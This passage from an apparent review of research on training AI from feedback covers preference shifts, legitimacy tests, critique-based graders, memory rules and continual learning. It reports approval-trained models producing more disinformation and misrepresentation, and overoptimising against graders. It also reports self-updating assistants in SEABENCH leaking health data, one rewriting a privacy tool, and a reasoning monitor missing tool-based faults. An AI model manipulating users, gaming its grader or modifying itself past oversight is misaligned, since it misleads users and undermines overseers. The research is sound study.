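In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a similar Llama model to win over an audience. The models wrote product pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each, and training reinforced the majority's choice. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts, which became less common.

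Many of the rates of harmful behavior were low to begin with, so a large relative increase can be a small absolute one. With the method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in the Llama model's product pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in every thousand.

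El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by the Llama model. People preferred the trained version's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated approval can produce text that real people like. But misrepresentation was too rare in those descriptions to explain most of the preference.

### Changes in real people

The best evidence that a chatbot can change what real people want comes from randomised trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that the versions' behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Another 1,506 people had a single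 conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people became less impressed by the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

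Yet people who used the warm versions became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They also reported about 6 points more sadness, on average, when conversations ended. That sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it. Because of this split, first-day ratings would overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later, and developers could mistake return visits for satisfaction even if people were enjoying the chatbot less. The most appealing version was only moderately warm, so training on ratings wouldn't necessarily make a model extremely warm. The researchers set each version's warmth in advance, so their trial shows that a chatbot can change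 what people want, but it doesn't show that training on feedback would teach a chatbot to do this.

Records of ordinary use give some idea of how people rate harmful influence when it occurs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. The most common severe type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

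In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation, so most of their figures describe a risk of harm rather than harm itself. People may also approve of such conversations because they genuinely want to hand over a decision.

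A reply can also influence people through what it leaves out. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may be one reason its users were less willing to make amends.

Findings about influence may not carry over between settings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, found that results differed between countries and between public policy, finance and health. None of these studies trained a model on real people's feedback and then tracked how their preferences changed, so nobody has yet observed the whole process that Carroll and colleagues describe.

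### When a change is legitimate

All useful advice changes people in some way. Carroll and colleagues count it as influence whenever a person's preferences develop differently than they otherwise would have, so good teachers and con artists both influence people. Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to change people. A system that preserved everyone's preferences would also go out of date, because values change between generations and when conditions shift suddenly (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). Developers therefore need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable.

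One test is whether people approve of the change afterwards. This works for the man who learns to love mathematics, and it would flag the messages that Claude's users regretted. But the man who now loves gossip also approves, because the change has affected how he judges it. Regret is therefore stronger evidence than approval, since it shows that the system has at least not persuaded the person to like the change. Regret can still mislead, because a person may come to resent sound advice after falling under someone else's influence.

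**Consent.** Another test is whether people agreed to the change in advance. A man who asks an app to help him enjoy exercise has agreed to a change in his tastes. But this test can fail, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she tells it to forget that and order fast food, the assistant must override either her earlier wish or her present one. People also can't always foresee what a change will be like, as with the would-be poet. And a system that talks to someone every day could influence what they consent to.

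Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how their own preferences should change. They suggest extending it so that a reward function can score a change from one set of preferences to another. The man could then object to the app making him a gossip fan even if he would enjoy the result. The extension would record his objection, but someone would still have to decide whether the objection should outweigh his later approval.

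A developer can ask how someone's preferences would have developed without the system. Randomised trials can estimate this for groups, but not for any one person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences away from such a baseline. The right baseline depends on the setting. For many systems it may be minimal intervention, but for an educational one it could be how preferences would develop with a human tutor.

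A limit on distance from the baseline treats good and bad changes alike. It could hold back a student who is rapidly learning to enjoy mathematics while permitting a small, harmful change in someone else. The baseline may also be bad, as when a lonely person would have become lonelier without help. If a developer measured each update against people's latest preferences, small permitted changes could add up, as in the coffee example.

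Sharma and colleagues judge influence by whether it leaves people with accurate beliefs, and with judgements and actions that fit their own values, meaning lasting principles rather than wishes in a particular situation. On this view, changing someone's behaviour or taking over a skill isn't harmful in itself. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost nothing that matters to their values. Following another person's guidance can also be acceptable.

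This test works well for false claims, which a developer can check. It is harder to apply to values, because they may not be apparent from a conversation and they can change. If the man used to value learning and now values amusement, a developer can't tell from the test whether he has lost sight of his values or revised them.

A developer could combine some of these tests by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on an older version of a system. After several months, both groups would answer the same questions about what they want, and each would judge the other's preferences. Differences in their answers would show how much the newer version had changed people's preferences. If both groups approved of the change, the developer would have better grounds for accepting it than users' thumbs-up ratings alone provide. If only the group using the newer version approved, the developer would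 face the same choice as in the video example. A developer who always deferred to the unchanged group would also have to reject the man's new love of mathematics.

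## Keeping feedback as text instead of a score

People can object in a written comment that an app is turning them into gossip fans, but a rating from 1 to 5 can't convey that. They can also point to the sentence that was wrong, or to the standard of good assistance that it broke. Kleine Buening and colleagues adjusted a model token by token using users' messages. Developers can also use comments to improve the model that scores replies, train a model to write replies that fit a given comment, or store what they learn in a memory without changing the model's weights.

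### Comments that rewrite the grader's instructions

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where an expert can judge quality but has time to judge only a few of the replies produced in training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI safety research. A grader based on the model being trained scored the replies from 0 to 100. The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus, which wrote a detailed critique of a reply before scoring it.

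The grader starts with the same instructions as the expert. For the stories, the researchers then improved those instructions in a cycle:

1. The expert critiques some of the model's newest stories.
2. A strong model compares the expert's critiques of 10 stories with the grader's own and writes a rubric, which tells the grader what to look for and how much it counts. The researchers generate 20 rubrics this way.
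3. They keep the three rubrics that best reproduce the expert's scores on a separate set of 800 stories.
4. The story-writing model trains for 50 steps against the grader using those rubrics.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average has not clearly fallen, training continues from step 4. If it has, the cycle starts again.

The last step detects overoptimisation, which doesn't show in the grader's scores. A small sample of the expert's scores is enough because the researchers need only an average. If the expert's scores vary by about 10 points from story to story, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of 1 point, so a fall of 3 points would be noticeable. By comparison, training directly on the expert's scores took about 150,000 scores. Ye and Benton check often because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

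### How much of the gap the comments closed

The researchers measured each method by how much of a performance gap it closed. The gap is the difference between the expert's average score for the starting model and for a model trained directly on the expert's scores. It was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows the best results and how many expert samples they used compared with direct training.

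| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics rewritten during training | 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on the expert's critiques | 80%, with 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubrics improved the stories by about 14 points, but the original instructions did slightly better for research plans. In both tasks, rewrites after the first added little. Most of the expert's work went into scores rather than comments. Each rubric drew on critiques of 10 stories, while choosing between rubrics took 800 scores.

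Changing the grader's weights worked much better. The grader learns to write critiques like the expert's before it gives a score. It needs thousands of critiques at the start, because training on a small number made the story grader agree less with the expert. Fresh critiques also mattered. When the researchers retrained the story model from the beginning, graders from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the original model's stories, did not.

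Another grader was trained only to predict the expert's scores. It had as much data as the grader that closed the whole gap for stories, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Graders trained on the critiques alone did as well as graders trained on both critiques and scores, so the critiques seem to contain most of what a grader needs. But the comparison is not quite fair to scores, because the score-only grader also gave scores without writing a critique first.

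The grader still turns its critique into a score at the end, and training reinforces the replies that score highest. The comments improve what the score measures, but two experts with opposite tastes would still have to share one score. The experiment had only one expert, an AI model whose instructions for judging stories spelled out its taste, including a dislike of clichés, so it doesn't show how the method would handle people who disagree or change their minds. The experiment also ran each method only once or twice.

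### Training a model to fit a comment

Luo, Liu and colleagues removed the grader's score from the training objective in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025). They trained a model on questions, answers and comments on those answers. The comment goes before the question, and the model learns to produce the answer that received it. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns to associate them with unfavourable comments. When someone uses the model, a favourable comment such as "correct and clear" goes before the question, and the model writes an answer to match.

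They call this a feedback-conditional policy, and its ideal form is:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

Here x is the question, o is an answer, c is the comment, p is the probability that a reviewer would make that comment about that answer, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the original model writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and a reviewer would call A "correct and clear" 10% of the time and B 60% of the time. The products are 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, so a model asked for a "correct and clear" answer writes B 60% of the time.

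In a second stage, the model answers new questions, each preceded by a favourable comment such as "correct and clear", and the reviewer comments on the answers. The model then trains on its answers paired with the reviewer's comments. If an answer is wrong, the model learns to associate it with criticism instead of the favourable comment.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO trained on the same reviewer's scores. On general reasoning, the method reached 47.8% and the best score-based method 47.5%, effectively a tie. The model did respond to the comments. After the first stage, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly on one mathematics test when a favourable comment came before the question, and 17.1% when a harsh one did.

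Text feedback can also start a harmful loop. When the favourable comments included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, which drew more of the same praise, and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye in a similar way, though its signal was a heart instead of a phrase.

Luo and colleagues describe their method as needing no scores or data filtering, but their experiment used both. GPT-5-nano scored each answer, and those scores determined which comments counted as favourable. For the first stage, the researchers also discarded questions that the original model always got right or always got wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They could do this because the questions had known answers, unlike a request for a tactful letter.

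The researchers show that the method also has an implicit score, because its ideal policy is the one RLHF would produce, with a KL weight of 1, if an answer's reward were the logarithm of p. But each possible comment has its own reward, so the developer doesn't have to choose one reward before training. A user who wants patience and a user who wants brevity can put different comments in front of the same question.

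### Rules stored outside the model

Storing feedback in memory keeps its words available after training ends. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent that wrote itself rules after each task while its weights stayed fixed. They work for The Memory Company and were testing its product, Spark. The agent handled 97 banking tasks from the same family of customer-service benchmarks that Kongsilp used, with another AI model playing the customers. It could search about 700 policy documents both with and without the memory.

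The agent received one of two levels of feedback. A verdict included only whether the agent had succeeded. After a failure, a correction also included the sequence of actions that would have solved the task. In a real company, a verdict might come from a customer who confirms that their problem is solved, and a correction from an expert who reviews the case.

After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule in WHEN–THEN form. One might read "WHEN a customer reports a lost card while abroad, THEN freeze the card before ordering a new one". Each rule also had a title and the question that a future agent might search for. If the agent had failed and received only a verdict, it could write a rule about what to avoid but not about what to do. During later tasks, the agent decided when to search the memory.

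The memory started empty, and the agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds. The last column shows how often a success was followed by another success on the same task.

| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
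| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Corrections helped both models substantially, but Mistral Large succeeded less consistently with corrections than with verdicts, perhaps because many of the newly solved tasks were ones it could not solve alone. Tablan and colleagues did not test verdicts with Sonnet 5.

The gains came from repeating tasks. When the agent first attempted the later tasks in a round, its memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet it succeeded about as often as without memory. A correction also contains the solution to a task the agent will soon see again. The customer's words vary each time, so the agent still has to recognise the situation, but the experiment doesn't show that it can handle new kinds of request.

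The rules did help a different model. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts when given the rules written by Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 succeeded on 31.4% when given Mistral's. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep what the old one learned, whereas it usually can't transfer changes to the old model's weights.

Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was never wrong. Real feedback is often wrong. For example, Kongsilp's customers gave sincere thanks after failed tasks, and a memory that treated those thanks as evidence of success would fill with bad rules.

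### Revising a user's record

Tablan and colleagues protect correct rules by forbidding the agent to weaken any rule marked as verified. If a later task seems to contradict a verified rule, the agent normally has to write a separate note. This makes sense for a bank's policies, which one confusing conversation shouldn't change. For personal preferences, the same protection could make the agent keep following an old preference after the user has changed his mind.

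PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), which Meta researchers introduced in February 2026, is designed for changing preferences. It keeps a record for each user, asks before acting, and revises the record when the user's preferences change.

An agent needs both kinds of feedback to serve the man who wanted long answers in March and short ones in September. In March, its record of his preferences is empty, so it can ask what he wants. By September, the record contains "prefers long answers", so the agent may see no reason to ask and learn of the change only from his reaction to a long answer. It can then replace the entry or narrow it to "short answers at work, long ones for holiday plans".

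But if the man has no steady view, the agent will treat a passing thought as a lasting instruction once it is written down. If the agent revises the record after every complaint, it will keep switching between long and short answers. Dating the entries would help, because the agent could see that he has changed his mind four times in a month and stop treating his latest view as settled.

### Useful entries that do harm elsewhere

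The main argument for memory is that people can read, edit and delete it. If a rule is wrong, removing it takes effect at once and doesn't make the model forget other abilities, as a weight update can. Deletion is harder when the system combines entries. Spark, for example, derives general rules from groups of related ones, so someone who deleted a user's comment would also have to find any rules based on it.

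A reader may not be able to tell that an entry is dangerous, because the danger can depend on where the agent uses it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistants worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and other files. They first handled ordinary tasks that rewarded thoroughness or speed, then different tasks in which the same habits could cause harm.

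Changes to memory often caused harm because the assistant lost track of when or where a piece of information applied. For example, collecting details from several sources helps when someone is preparing for a medical appointment, but if the assistant turns this into a rule for all future tasks, it may include health information in a message to an employer. In one case, an assistant rewrote a tool so that it hid private details only when asked, instead of by default.

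The assistants that updated themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for assistants that didn't. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of those tasks, while the unchanged assistants never did. The safety comparison exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks that the unchanged assistant handled safely and the updated one didn't. Across all the tasks they tried, the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 safety tests (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). These figures also come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often ordinary updates cause harm.

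The researchers also built a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before the assistant acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 89% of the failures caused by changes to memory but only 55% of those caused by changes to tools. In the tool cases, the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the tool's code.

### Forgetting without changing the weights

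Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting either. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Gemini 3.6 Flash several groups of tasks in sequence, such as querying databases and then handling customer requests. They compared three methods that leave the model's weights fixed. ReasoningBank stores notes and retrieves the one most similar to the current task. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt that the agent sees for every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and the code that runs the agent.

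The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four sequences. The losses combine accuracy drops before the agent practised a group of tasks and drops after it moved on.

| Method | Gain after practising a group | Losses around practice on other groups | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

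GEPA learned the most and lost the most, because every new rule went into a prompt that all tasks shared. In one sequence of three databases, rules for the first database initially filled the whole rules section of the prompt, but only 40% of it by the end. Accuracy on that database fell from 7.5 points above the starting level to 2 points below it.

The worst losses came when similar requests needed opposite responses. In one group of tasks, customers left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, customers gave all the details and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA first raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 points. During practice on the complete ones, the agent rewrote its instructions to act without asking, and only 2.5 points of that gain remained.

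Separate notes didn't solve this problem. ReasoningBank's gain on the incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5, even though the old notes were still in its memory. By then, 52% of searches for those requests returned a note from the complete requests. The two kinds of request use almost the same words, so a similarity search can't distinguish them. When the tasks came from very different domains, the agent never retrieved notes from the wrong domain once it had notes from the right one, and it forgot nothing.

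The same thing could happen to a user who wants short answers about work and long ones about holidays. A memory could contain both preferences and still return the wrong one when the user asks about a work trip. Each entry would need to include when it applies, and the agent would need to search by that condition as well as by topic.

### Where changing the weights did better

Chen and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares prompt-based and weight-based methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. The prompt-based methods were GEPA and ACE, which maintains a written playbook. The weight-based methods included GRPO and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains the model on new data while pulling it towards its previous version.

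Changing the weights worked better when the model had to build up skills in different fields, first using tools, then answering questions about company finances, then answering biology questions. GEPA raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three fields.

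Updating the weights could also work better when the useful pattern was weak. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to about 62%, while GEPA and ACE got worse on later years. The 62% is uncertain because each year had only 50 test reports, and only one later year remained by the end of the sequence. GRPO also updates the weights, but it got worse too. It depends on the reward for each prediction, and share prices made that reward very noisy.

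The researchers tested the methods on facts that had changed on Wikipedia, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the right ones. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 on the last set, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15. That drop disappeared when the researchers removed edits that changed only formatting and gave credit for partly correct answers. In this revised test, GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts and its score on unchanged facts held steady, while SDFT hardly learned the new facts.

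Both approaches helped agents carry out chains of actions in an email program. On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which approach worked better because the starting models were different.

Ye and Benton's results also support changing the weights. Using GEPA to improve the task prompts closed none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for research plans. Training against a grader that had learned from the critiques closed 80% to 100%. But the prompt method used fewer expert samples, so part of the difference may come from the amount of feedback.

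We can't tell from these comparisons whether a memory like Spark is more stable than a weight update. GEPA and ACE put everything they have learned into the text the model sees for each task, whereas Spark lets the agent search for separate rules. None of these experiments compared a searchable memory like Spark with weight updates on the same tasks, and none tested either on a person whose preferences reversed.

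The results suggest that how well text works depends on whether someone can state the preference. "Short answers at work" fits in one line, which the user can check and delete. A taste in stories is harder to write down. Even a detailed rubric closed only about a third of the gap for stories, so the model learned much of what the expert valued only when the grader's weights changed too. What is stored in the weights is also the hardest part for a user to inspect or correct.
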